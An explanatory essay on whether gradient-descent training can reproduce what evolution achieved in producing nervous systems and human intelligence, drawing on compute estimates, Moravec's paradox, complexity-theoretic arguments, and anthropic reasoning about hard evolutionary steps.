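# Can training neural networks repeat in months what evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce?

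## What natural selection and gradient descent each do

In natural selection, inherited variants spread through a population because the organisms that carry them leave more offspring than others. Over roughly 600 million years, it produced every animal nervous system, from the loose mesh of nerve cells in a jellyfish to the human brain. Gradient descent is a method for training an artificial neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Companies run it for weeks or months, and the resulting networks can play Go better than any person, hold a conversation and write computer code.

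Natural selection and gradient descent both start with something that can do almost nothing and improve it through a very long series of small changes. Because of this similarity, people who forecast human-level AI (AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks) often look to evolution for evidence. Evolution is the only process known to have produced a human mind, and it was slow. But the similarity is loose, and people disagree partly because they mean different things when they ask whether a computer could repeat what evolution did.

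### Natural selection as a search

In each generation, parents pass on their genes with small random differences, caused by copying errors and, in sexual species, by the mixing of two parents' genes. Each new genome (an organism's complete set of genetic material) directs the growth of a body and a nervous system. How well the animal then feeds, flees, learns and mates affects how many offspring it leaves. Variants carried by animals that leave more offspring make up a larger share of the next generation. Biologists call an organism's expected number of surviving offspring its fitness.

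Suppose a mutation makes a worm react slightly faster to touch, and worms with the mutation leave 1% more offspring. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by 1% each generation. Starting from one carrier in 10,000 worms, the mutation reaches half the population after about 925 generations. But most new mutations with so small an advantage disappear by chance while they are still rare.

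The worm's offspring count is a crude signal. It depends not only on the faster reflex but also on the state of the worm's gut, the weather and nearby predators, and it doesn't identify the gene that helped.

Evolution also shapes the brain indirectly, through the genome. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a long study of AI timelines written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes evolution as a search over compact genomes that code for large brains. (TAI is transformative AI, roughly AI that could multiply the growth rate of the world economy.) The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, while the brain has some 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between neurons. The genome is too small to list all those connections, so genes set rules for growth and learning, and experience shapes much of what the rules leave open. Selection changes the learners over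 generations in an outer loop, while each animal learns during its own life in an inner loop. What an animal learns is lost when it dies unless others have picked it up.

### When nervous systems appeared

The oldest nervous systems were probably nerve nets, diffuse meshes of neurons with no brain, like those of living jellyfish and the freshwater polyp *Hydra*. *In vivo replication of a fully functional nerve net* gives 600 million years as the time simple nets took to evolve into today's complex nervous systems. It also places the first neurons in the common ancestor of jellyfish and humans, whose descendants split more than 650 million years ago, which would make neurons at least that old. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* gives a later start, probably in the late Ediacaran, the period that ended about 539 million years ago. Moroz and Romanova (2023) argue in *Homologous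 vs. homocratic neurons* that neurons may have evolved two or even three times.

An error of 100 million years changes a 600-million-year total by about a sixth, which matters little in estimates of computation because the other quantities are uncertain by factors of ten or more.

The later dates are more certain. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* (Lancaster, 2024) reviews what changed at each stage, and the table lists those changes with the usual dates.

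| Group | First appeared (million years ago) | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Animals with nerve nets | about 600 (estimates run from about 540 to over 650) | Neurons joined in a diffuse net |
| Vertebrates | about 520 | A brain with three main regions, growing from a neural tube |
| Mammals | about 220 | The neocortex, with neurons in six layers |
| Primates | about 66 (perhaps 74) | More cortical neurons, more densely packed |
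| *Homo sapiens* | about 0.3 | About twice the cortical neurons of other great apes, an increase that built up along the human lineage |

The last evolutionary steps to human cognition seem to have added more of the same kinds of neurons. Lancaster finds no confirmed type of neuron that only humans have, and notes that animals with more neurons tend to have greater cognitive ability, even across very distantly related species (an octopus has about 500 million neurons, almost ten times as many as a mouse). But this is a correlation, and Lancaster says biologists have yet to show which changes caused human cognition.

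### Gradient descent in miniature

Suppose a network has only two parameters, *a* and *b*. It multiplies its input by *a*, then multiplies the result by *b* to get its output. (Real networks put a simple non-linear step between layers; without it, extra layers would add nothing.) If *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 3, an input of 2 gives an output of 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3. The training data give 5 as the right answer, so the error, measured as the square of the difference, is (3 − 5)² = 4.

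The next step is to work out how fast the error would change if each parameter grew a little. Calculus gives −24 for *a* and −4 for *b*, and this pair of numbers is called the gradient. Both are negative, so raising either parameter slightly lowers the error, and at this point *a* has six times the effect of *b*. Gradient descent multiplies each number by a small factor, here one hundredth, and subtracts the result from the parameter. So *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.74 and *b* from 3 to 3.04. The same input now gives about 4.5, and the error has dropped from 4 to 0.25. Training repeats this update on other examples, usually in batches, until the error stops falling or the budget runs out.

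The two numbers are calculated with mostly the same arithmetic. Both calculations start with how the error depends on the output (−4 here), then work backwards through the network, multiplying by one local factor after another. This method, called backpropagation, gives the gradient for every parameter in a single backward pass, whether the network has two parameters or 405 billion, as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B does.

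For an animal such as a worm, natural selection yields one offspring count at the end of its life, for all its genes together, whereas backpropagation computes a separate correction for every parameter after every batch of training data. Researchers disagree about how much computation this saves.

People, not gradient descent, choose the layout of the network, the data and the measure of error. They try variants and keep what works, so the outer loop in machine learning is mostly human research.

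### How companies train a large model

Pre-training comes first and has usually taken most of the computation. The network processes human-made text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The error is large when the network gave a low probability to the actual next token. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on 300 billion tokens, and nearly every one was used to correct the network.

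Reinforcement learning trains a network with a reward for results instead of examples to copy. Cotra sketches how a customer-service system could combine the stages of training. Developers train a network on text from the internet, then train it further to predict what human agents said in recorded calls. After that, the network answers callers itself, people rate its replies, and further training pushes it towards replies that would earn high ratings. This feedback is a little closer to an offspring count, since one score can cover a whole attempt, but training still uses a gradient to update the parameters.

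A large training run takes about three months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, lists 95 days for GPT-4, 100 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for Llama 3.1-405B and 90 for xAI's Grok 3, which came out in February 2025 and is the most recent frontier model in its table of durations. Epoch AI finds that training times at the frontier have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, but it expects little benefit from runs longer than about nine months, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Single runs are therefore likely to keep taking months.

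### Counting the arithmetic

Comparing a brain with a training run requires a common unit, usually the FLOP, or floating-point operation. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, while FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures its speed.

A brain's computing power can be estimated as the number of FLOP/s a computer would need to do the same tasks, since brains do not run on floating-point arithmetic. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. He relies most on estimating the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to do those tasks. Cotra quotes his figures of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each passing a signal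 about 0.1 to 2 times a second. That makes between 10^13 and 2×10^15 signals per second, and a computer would need one or more FLOP for each.

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. He finds estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is required at under 10%. He assumes enough memory and the right software, which may be very hard to create. Neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, asks readers to treat the figures as tentative.

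Cotra estimates a human lifetime at 10^24 FLOP by multiplying 10^15 FLOP/s by a billion seconds (about 32 years), roughly the time an intelligent person takes to get from infancy to peak productivity. Carlsmith's plausible range would put the total between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP.

Grok 3 took about 3.5×10^26 FLOP to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. That equals the computation of 350 such lifetimes, done in 90 days, or of about 45,000 brains running for the whole period. The figure would be three or four lifetimes at the top of Carlsmith's range for the brain and 35,000 at the bottom. Epoch AI gives about 5×10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, the largest run in its published figures. So unless the brain does far more computation than Carlsmith thinks likely, the largest training runs already use more arithmetic than a person's brain does while growing up.

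### Four meanings of "reproduce"

"Can training reproduce what evolution produced?" sounds like one question, but it covers at least four.

The most literal way to repeat evolution is to simulate it. A programmer would put a population of very simple nervous systems in a simulated world and let them breed until an intelligent one evolved. Cotra's example of a starting system is a randomly connected net of a few dozen cells. She roughly estimates that all the animal brains in evolutionary history performed 10^41 FLOP, so a full rerun is far beyond present computers.

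Another goal is to match only abilities, with a system that does what an animal or a person can do, whatever its history. A stricter goal is to match human sample efficiency, which means learning a new skill from about as little experience as a person needs. One could also try to copy the brain's design, with machinery that works the way neurons and brain regions do. Carlsmith's estimates do not assume such a copy, and he points out that the most efficient way to perform a task need not resemble the brain's way.

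A single system can do well on some of these tests and poorly on others. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned Go by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. According to Carlsmith, it played about 5 million games. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000, so the program needed about 27 lifetimes of heavy play, which is poor sample efficiency. Its training did not repeat evolution, and its network resembles a brain only in the loose sense that all such networks do. GPT-3 shows a similar gap between ability and sample efficiency with text. Cotra estimates that its training data amount to about 100 lifetimes of experience at human reading speed.

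The computation needed for training also depends on what the network is trained to do. In Cotra's model, training takes more computation when it takes more experience to tell whether a change to the network has helped. A second or so is enough for predicting the next word, but testing whether a network can master a complicated job over several months may take months of simulated time. With the same assumptions about the network's size, her median estimate is 10^31 FLOP if a test lasts seconds to minutes, and 10^38 FLOP, ten million times as much, if it lasts hours to decades. These totals reflect the algorithms of 2020, and the ratio between them matters more than either one. Cotra was unsure whether the long tests are needed at all, because what a network learns from predicting text might carry over to skills that take longer to test, with little extra training.

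People who compare training with evolution tend towards one of three views. Some hold that natural selection's search was so vast that no computer could repeat it, so hopes of reaching a human-level mind this way are mistaken. Others take evolution as proof that a process without foresight can find such a mind, and treat the computation evolution used as an upper limit on how much is needed. A third group thinks that training follows a different route that needs less computation, because it has gradients to guide it and a vast stock of human-made data to learn from. On this view, the amount of computation evolution used is a poor guide to how much training will need.

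## The view that evolution's search is too large to repeat

At full strength, the argument that evolution's search is too large to repeat goes like this:

1. Competent animal behaviour depends on inherited structure. A foal can stand and walk within hours of birth, before it has had time to learn much, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate in this way.
2. Natural selection found that structure only by trying an immense number of variants.
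3. Each trial was a real animal in the real world. Physics, weather, predators and parasites came free, whereas a programmer would have to simulate whichever of them mattered.
4. No training run comes near that much trial and error. Cotra's rough figure for evolution's computation is 200 trillion times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.
5. So months of training will not yield the equivalent.

The size of evolution's search would stop engineers from matching its results only if no method that needs less computation could find the same structure, or a different one that works as well. Flight took millions of years to evolve, but the Wright brothers built an aeroplane in about four years. Anyone who thinks minds are different has to explain why engineers can't find a faster way to produce them too.

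### Brooks and Moravec on what took so long

In 1990 many AI researchers were writing programs that reasoned with symbols, such as statements in a logical language. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, argued that they had started at the wrong end. Rodney Brooks, who led the mobile robot group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drew part of his case from the timing of evolution. He put the first single cells at 3.5 billion years ago, the first vertebrates at 550 million, the immediate predecessors of the great apes at 18 million and humans in roughly their present form at 2.5 million. Writing is less than 5,000 years old. (Other sources date some of these events differently, but the pattern is the same.)

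On these dates, about 97% of vertebrate history had passed before anything much like an ape existed. Brooks infers that problem solving, language, expert knowledge and reason are "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". By that essence he means the ability to move around in a changing environment and sense enough of it to survive and reproduce. He considers this ability much harder because evolution took far longer to produce it.

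Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that engineers found it fairly easy to make computers play checkers or do well on intelligence tests, but very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has been refining sight and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, but has had little time to refine abstract thought, which is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People therefore find abstract thought difficult, even though it may not be difficult in itself.

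Brooks considers the objection that symbols were perhaps the key invention, since everything sped up once they appeared, and that AI researchers could therefore skip the long early stages. He replies that mobile robots that relied on symbols performed worse than robots built from the bottom up, because symbols are of little use unless they match what a robot's sensors and motors can do.

His evidence was a family of robots from his own laboratory. Genghis, a one-kilogram robot with six legs, walked over rough ground with no central model of its body. Its builders added one ability at a time, such as lifting a leg over an obstacle, and never changed the control network that already worked. Herbert wandered through offices and took empty soda cans from desks. Two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, chased moving objects without hitting them, using a program that fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates.

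None of these robots comes close to an animal. But engineers designed them by hand within a few years, and the robots did simple versions of what Brooks calls the hard part, so they are poor evidence that it requires evolution's search. Brooks was arguing against AI based on symbols, not against trained networks, and he says in a footnote that his approach has nothing to do with neural networks.

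### Time as a measure of difficulty

Brooks and Moravec both infer how difficult a skill is from how long it took to evolve. This inference is unsound because selection did not favour each skill throughout the period, and the number of trials per year did not stay roughly constant.

Selection favours a skill only where it helps an animal leave more offspring. Brains use a lot of energy (about a fifth of the body's energy at rest in humans), and a fish that could reason abstractly might leave no more offspring than its neighbours. Abstract reasoning could then be missing for hundreds of millions of years even if it were easy to evolve. Engineers can also easily make some things that no animal has evolved, such as wheels on an axle.

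The number of trials per year varies enormously between species. The small worm *C. elegans* grows from egg to adult in about three days, so about 100 million generations of these worms fit into a million years. Only 40,000 human generations of 25 years each fit into the same time, in much smaller populations. This correction supports Brooks's argument, because the human lineage had so few trials that the last steps to human thought must have been fairly small for selection to find them. That fits Lancaster's evidence that those steps mostly added more of the same kinds of neurons.

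But they were small steps from an ape's brain. The short history of reasoning suggests how much search evolution needed to add reasoning to an animal that could already see, move, remember and live in groups, but not how much a system needs if it starts with none of these abilities and learns from text by people who can already reason. Brooks makes the earlier abilities a condition ("once the essence of being and reacting are available"), though people who cite him for the claim that reasoning is easy tend to leave it out.

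Moravec's chronology also begins with almost three billion years before the first vertebrate. For most of that time no organism had a nervous system, so the delay can't have been due to the difficulty of wiring one. The time evolution took to produce something is therefore weak evidence of how difficult it was. Moravec's observation about robots does not depend on that evidence, and experiments can test how well the observation has held up.

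### The cost of a blind search

In *Evolution and the structure of learning agents* (2012), Alok Raj, an engineer at Cisco, tried to work out directly how much work the search takes. He claims that no learner can be efficient at everything, and that to learn a set of skills quickly, an agent must start with certain information about its world, which he calls microconcepts. An agent that lacks them can get them only through evolution, by changing first and finding out afterwards whether the change helped. Raj offers this as a hypothesis and does not prove it.

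He then supposes that an efficient learner needs *C* correct bits at the start, and that an agent without them has to get *R* bits right together before it improves at all. Each generation tries all 2^*R* combinations of the next *R* bits and keeps the best one, so the search takes *C*/*R* generations. Testing an agent means letting it learn, and the cost of a test rises in proportion to the number of bits it has already accumulated, at a rate *κ* per bit. Adding up the generations gives

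cost = ½ × 2^*R* × *κ* × *C*² / *R*.

For a learner comparable to a human, Raj sets *C* at 400 million bits, within the range of estimates for the useful information in the human genome. A full test takes 25 years, so *κ* is 25 years divided by 400 million. With *R* at 30, the total is 1.7×10^17 years of agents' lives, which would take 170 million years with a billion agents alive at a time.

This is surprisingly close to the real history of animals, but the agreement means little because the estimate depends almost entirely on *R*. Raj does not measure *R* in any living thing. He picked 30 because 2^30 is about a billion, the number of agents he had put in each generation. If *R* were 10, the total would be about 350,000 times smaller. He also assumes asexual evolution and leaves open how low the total could be if every method were allowed.

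The two main restrictions on Raj's claim matter more for trained networks. First, it covers only unassisted learning, in which nobody passes the agent any information about its environment, so it leaves out pre-training on human-made text. Second, the step that takes the most computation in his estimate is trying out changes blindly, which gradient descent avoids. Raj cites backpropagation as good progress in assisted learning, which he sets aside. His formula therefore estimates the computation needed to learn without human data or gradients, and current training uses both.

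### A proof about learning from human behaviour

Learning from human-made data is the most obvious shortcut to repeating evolution's search. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer a mathematical proof that such learning is hopeless. The group includes cognitive scientists and computer scientists, and Iris van Rooij works at Radboud University in the Netherlands.

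Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many samples of human behaviour as she likes. Each sample pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, both written as strings of zeros and ones. She has to find a program, no longer than a fixed limit, that responds to new situations in a human-like way. They call this problem AI-by-Learning.

They deliberately make her task easy. The data contain no errors, she may use any learning method, even one not yet invented, and a suitable program is certain to exist. The standard for "human-like" is also very low. Suppose there are eight possible behaviours and a person might show two of them in a given situation. A random choice is then right 25% of the time, and the program only has to beat this by a margin that does not shrink too fast as situations become more complex. If a situation takes 100 bits to describe,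 a success rate of 25.01% could be enough. The method for finding the program is also allowed to fail most of the time.

Their theorem is that AI-by-Learning is intractable. Formally, it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which computer scientists know no fast method and believe none exists. A method is fast in this sense if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For a situation of *n* = 100 bits, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2^*n* steps needs about 10^30.

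The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of bit strings, each labeled yes or no, with a guarantee that either a short, fast program can predict every label or no program of that length can do noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to determine which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable.

If a fast method for AI-by-Learning existed, one could give it the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run it several times and test the resulting programs on fresh samples. If the best program beat chance, the labels would be predictable, and otherwise they would not. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore conclude that no fast method for AI-by-Learning can exist.

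They also claim that any system built in the next few decades or so will be a "decoy" that resembles human thought only superficially, as careful testing will show. Van Rooij and Guest (2026) repeat this claim in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*.

### Guerzhoy's reply

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto disputes the step that gives the strings and labels to the learning method. He points out that this method only had to work on human behaviour, while the data in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern that a fast program can generate. A method could learn human behaviour well but fail on such data, in which case it would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction.

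The proof holds if the method has to succeed on every such pattern, which is how the paper's appendix defines the problem. But then it shows only that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. One example is the output of a cryptographic hash function, a procedure that scrambles its input so thoroughly that examples don't help predict the next output. Human behaviour is much more regular; people's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess.

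Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out tasks that computers can already learn. The mathematics is not specific to people, so one could replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and conclude that no computer can feasibly learn to classify the photographs. Neural networks have done this since 2012. The same reasoning would even imply that learning to tell dark pictures from light ones is intractable.

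A defender might say that people can follow any procedure with pen and paper, so their behaviour includes patterns as hard as any in Perfect-vs-Chance. Guerzhoy answers that the procedure may be much easier to learn if the data include the written working, and that leaving the working out makes the problem artificial, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret key. He also doubts that people carry out arbitrary procedures, as opposed to ones close to those already known.

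This refutes the proof as published, but not its conclusion. Guerzhoy says he has not shown that human behaviour is learnable. He thinks a valid proof would need an exact mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has, and would probably also have to deal with inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to find some patterns more readily than others. Networks designed for images learn easily from photographs because their bias suits photographs. Some network may have a bias that suits human behaviour equally well, but nobody may ever find it. Someone who believes evolution's search is too large to repeat would add that finding the right bias is what took evolution so long. So the theorem does not settle whether there is a shortcut.

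Language models also pose a problem for van Rooij and colleagues, who write that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard. Yet a language model predicts the next word of human text far better than chance. They could reply that text is a narrow sample of behaviour, and that the theorem concerns how the resources needed grow as situations become more complex, so success at one level of complexity does not refute it. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but it weakens their claim about today's systems.

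### How far each of them goes

None of these writers defends the whole argument from evolution. Brooks hoped that his approach would eventually produce human-level intelligence, and Moravec expected robots to reach it within about fifty years. Both wanted engineers to work on perception and movement, and neither thought the work would take millions of years.

Raj comes closest to this view, since he argues from the resources evolution required to a limit on how fast machines can improve. He rejects the idea that AI systems could quickly design ever more capable successors. Van Rooij and colleagues reach the most pessimistic conclusion about human-like AI, but their proof doesn't use the size of evolution's search. They also accept that human thought may be a form of computation, and that a machine could therefore reproduce it in principle.

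*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a blog post about Cotra's report, counts the activity of atoms as well as neurons and estimates that evolution took 10^70 calculations (the quantities it lists multiply to about 10^60). Either figure is far more than any foreseeable computer could perform. But the post says this doesn't make transformative AI impossible, because researchers already have human brains to study and build on.

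Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's often-cited *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) estimates that a straightforward simulation of evolution would remain infeasible even if computers kept improving at their historical rate for another century. The paper leaves open the possibility of human-level AI, because engineers might search far more efficiently than natural selection did, or design much of the system without such a search.

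## The view that evolution shows human-level AI is within reach

Hans Moravec argued in 1976 that since evolution produced the human mind without a plan or any understanding of brains, people, who can plan and experiment, should be able to do it too. In a passage that Shulman and Bostrom (2012) quote in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, he compared AI to heavier-than-air flight, where "birds, bats and insects clearly demonstrated the possibility" before people mastered it. He thought the existence of animals that think should likewise make engineers confident that they can soon build machines that think. But people had watched birds for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane, so a working example in nature doesn't show how soon engineers will match it.

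### Chalmers's version

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) gave the argument two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do it, people can do it too within centuries. He concluded that human-level AI will arrive in that time unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops it.

Chalmers listed several ways to resist the argument: evolution might have had non-mechanical help, a history too complex to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. In response, he added the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, limiting the argument to evolution without such help or luck. This makes the step from evolution to engineers safer, but it makes the premise that evolution produced human intelligence harder to establish. Although everyone who accepts evolution agrees that humans evolved, nobody has observed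 that they did so without extraordinary luck.

He claimed only that the argument makes a *prima facie* case. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. He thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, not building faster computers.

### Two arguments from the same premises

Shulman and Bostrom separate two arguments that people had been running together. Both begin with these premises:

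1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then producing it is "non-hard" for evolution. (Roughly, it happens on most planets with life.)

The argument from problem difficulty adds two more:

3. If human intelligence is non-hard for evolution, then human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably build it before too long.

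The argument from evolutionary algorithms has a claim about computing power instead:

5. Computers will before long be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the selection that led to human intelligence. They would do it with genetic algorithms, programs that keep a population of candidate solutions, vary them at random and breed from the best.

Premise 1 is not in doubt, and Shulman and Bostrom are willing to grant premise 4. Premise 5 looks weak, since they estimate that a straightforward rerun of evolution is far out of reach. They say engineers might have to make the search up to thirty orders of magnitude more efficient.

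Premise 3 avoids that problem, but it requires some confidence in engineers, for which the history of life provides no evidence. Shulman and Bostrom add that someone with enough confidence in engineers doesn't need the argument, because that person would already expect engineers to solve even problems that blind evolution never could. The argument is therefore most useful to people who expect engineers to do somewhat better than evolution, but not far better.

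That leaves premise 2, which both arguments need.

### Evolution's computation as a ceiling

Forecasters use a related, quantitative argument. Engineers with as much computation as evolution performed on the way to the human brain could rerun the search even if they had no better method, and a better method would reduce the computation needed. Since blind search on that scale was enough once, directed search on the same scale should be enough again. Evolution's total is then an upper limit on the computation human-level AI needs rather than an estimate of it.

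In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, a set of slides for a talk, Shulman expects the real requirement to be well below the limit. Random mutation explores only small changes to what already exists, whereas people can use theory, planning and foresight. People have made things that were hard for evolution to produce, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear reactors. Much of natural selection also went toward problems that AI developers can ignore. It shaped the molecules that supply cells with energy, which computers don't need because they run on electricity, and immune systems, which had to keep adapting to parasites.

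Cotra's figure of 10^41 FLOP is the best-known upper limit of this kind, though she gave it a weight of only 10% in her forecast, according to CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety. A commenter in the forum discussion *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* rejects such figures entirely, because a theory based on evolution's total computation would never have predicted the success of deep learning. That criticism would be fair if the figures were predictions of the computation needed, but they are upper limits, so success with less computation doesn't count against them.

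Evolution's computation is an upper limit on what human-level AI requires only if the estimate counts everything that contributed, which may include the animals' surroundings as well as their brains. One run of evolution must also be enough to produce human intelligence. Its success on Earth doesn't show this, because it may have been luck, like winning the lottery with a single ticket.

### Why the success on Earth proves less than it seems to

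Shulman compares intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find their way. If sonar were almost impossible to evolve, people would not expect to find it on their planet. They do, so it is probably not that hard to evolve. The same reasoning fails for intelligence, because nobody exists to ask how hard intelligence is to evolve on planets where it never did. This bias is called an observation selection effect.

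Shulman and Bostrom describe two extremes. In the "non-hard" case, there are many simple algorithms for intelligence, and a smooth path of small improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human brains, so most planets with life develop human-level intelligence. In the "hard" case, workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so only one in 10^1000 planets with life develops human-level intelligence. If the universe is large enough, this still happens somewhere, and the inhabitants of that planet would look back on an unbroken line of ancestors leading to themselves, just as people on Earth do.

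In the hard case, 10^41 FLOP would be enough for only one attempt at rerunning evolution, and almost every attempt would fail. An engineer who tried it would probably get animals, but none with human-level intelligence.

### Two ways to reason from one's own existence

Human existence may be evidence for the non-hard case, depending on how people should reason from the fact that they exist, which philosophers dispute. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all observers of some kind, such as all members of civilisations. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that, other things equal, they should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist.

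Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people, each in a separate numbered room. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You find yourself in one of the rooms. With SSA alone, heads and tails are still equally likely, because everyone is in a room either way. With SIA, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it puts 100 times as many people in rooms.

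You then learn that your room number is 7. Everyone has a number of 10 or lower after heads, but only 1% of people do after tails, so this evidence favours heads by 100 to 1. With SSA alone, the chance of heads is now 100/101. With SIA, the new evidence exactly cancels the earlier shift towards tails, so the chance is one half.

In a hypothetical universe with a million living planets, intelligence evolves either on half of them or on exactly one, and both possibilities seem equally likely at first. Under SSA, your own existence doesn't change these odds, since in either case every member of a civilisation lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. Under SIA, the odds become 500,000 to 1 that intelligence evolves easily, if civilisations are all about the same size.

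In Shulman and Bostrom's extreme cases, SIA favours non-hard intelligence by a factor of 10^1000. Even if all the other evidence made hard intelligence a trillion trillion times more likely, a believer in SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against one cent that it is false. Many people take such results as a reason to distrust SIA. SIA also makes it almost certain, before any astronomical observation, that the universe is enormous or infinite.

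Even the self-indication assumption (SIA) doesn't favour the view that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. If intelligence usually appeared early in a planet's history, few civilisations would find that theirs took over four billion years to appear, as ours did.

Philosophers have not settled which assumption is right. SIA would be almost enough by itself to defend premise 2. If we accept only SSA, premise 2 needs support from facts about evolution that the selection effect does not guarantee.

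### Crows, octopuses and elephants

The selection effect guarantees only that everything required for human intelligence evolved at least once among human ancestors. If an ability also evolved separately in several other branches of life, that is good evidence of how easily it evolves.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles do, and they remember, signal to each other visually and use tools. The crow and human lines split about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split off about 100 million years ago, use tools and have some sense of number. Shulman and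 Bostrom cite a review that ranks them with the non-human great apes.

The case of the crow would be weaker if birds and mammals had inherited their advanced brain circuits from a common ancestor. Birds have no six-layered neocortex, but similar circuits handle sight and hearing in both groups. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, compared how these circuits develop in chicks, geckos and mice. They found that neurons at matching points in the circuits form at different times and in different parts of the embryonic brain, which suggests that birds and mammals evolved the circuits separately.

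So evolution probably did not need extraordinary luck to get from a worm's nervous system to a crow's. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that the luck could have come earlier, in something all these animals inherited. Eyes evolved separately many times, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. Some obscure feature of early neurons may similarly have made large, clever brains possible later. If Moroz and Romanova are right that neurons evolved two or three times, the evolution of neurons is less likely to have been the step that needed extraordinary luck.

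The luck could also have come later, in the step from crow-level to human-level intelligence. No other living species has human-level intelligence, and an octopus's way of thinking may not extend that far, just as a chess program's methods don't extend to conversation. However, humans may be alone because the first species to reach that level fills the niche and stops others from reaching it. Neanderthals were close relatives with large brains, and researchers still debate whether modern humans drove them to extinction.

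### What the timing of evolution shows

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time intelligent life took to appear on Earth is similar to the lifetime of the Sun. Intelligent life took about four billion years to appear, and the brightening Sun will probably make the planet unfit for complex life in about another billion. Nothing obvious connects the pace of evolution with the lifetime of a star, so there is no reason to expect this similarity.

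Carter considered three possibilities for how long intelligence usually takes to evolve. If it usually took far less time than a planet has, humans should have appeared much earlier. If it usually took about as long as a planet has, the timescales of two unrelated processes would match by coincidence. He preferred the third possibility, that it usually takes far longer. In that case, most planets would run out of time, and on the few where intelligence did evolve, it would tend to appear late.

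On this account, evolution had to get through one or more hard steps. Carter's later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), defines a hard step as one that is "against the odds within the allowed time".

The economist Robin Hanson (1998) explained the consequences with an example about locks. Suppose people each have an hour to open five locks by trial and error, and you hear only about those who succeed. The locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the successful cases, the two easy locks take about their usual times, but the three hard ones each take roughly a quarter of an hour, as would a lock that normally took a million years. Hanson therefore warned against concluding from life's early start on Earth that life starts easily.

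The timing does give a rough estimate of how many hard steps there were. If there were *n* of them, the chance of completing them all by a given time rises with the *n*th power of that time. When all the steps are completed in time, they divide the available time into *n* + 1 parts of about equal average length, including the time left after the last step. Earth has about 5.5 billion habitable years in total, and about one fifth of them, 1.1 billion, are left, so the best guess is four hard steps. Carter first estimated one or two, when scientists expected the biosphere to last several billion more years, and later raised his estimate to five or six.

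Human intelligence is unlikely to have required a very large number of hard steps. It arose after four fifths of the available time had passed. If it required *n* hard steps, the chance that a planet where evolution succeeded would have finished this early is 0.8^*n*. That is 21% for seven steps, about 1% for twenty and about two in ten billion for a hundred. It is therefore very unlikely that the human line went through hundreds of improbable improvements to the brain, one after another, by luck.

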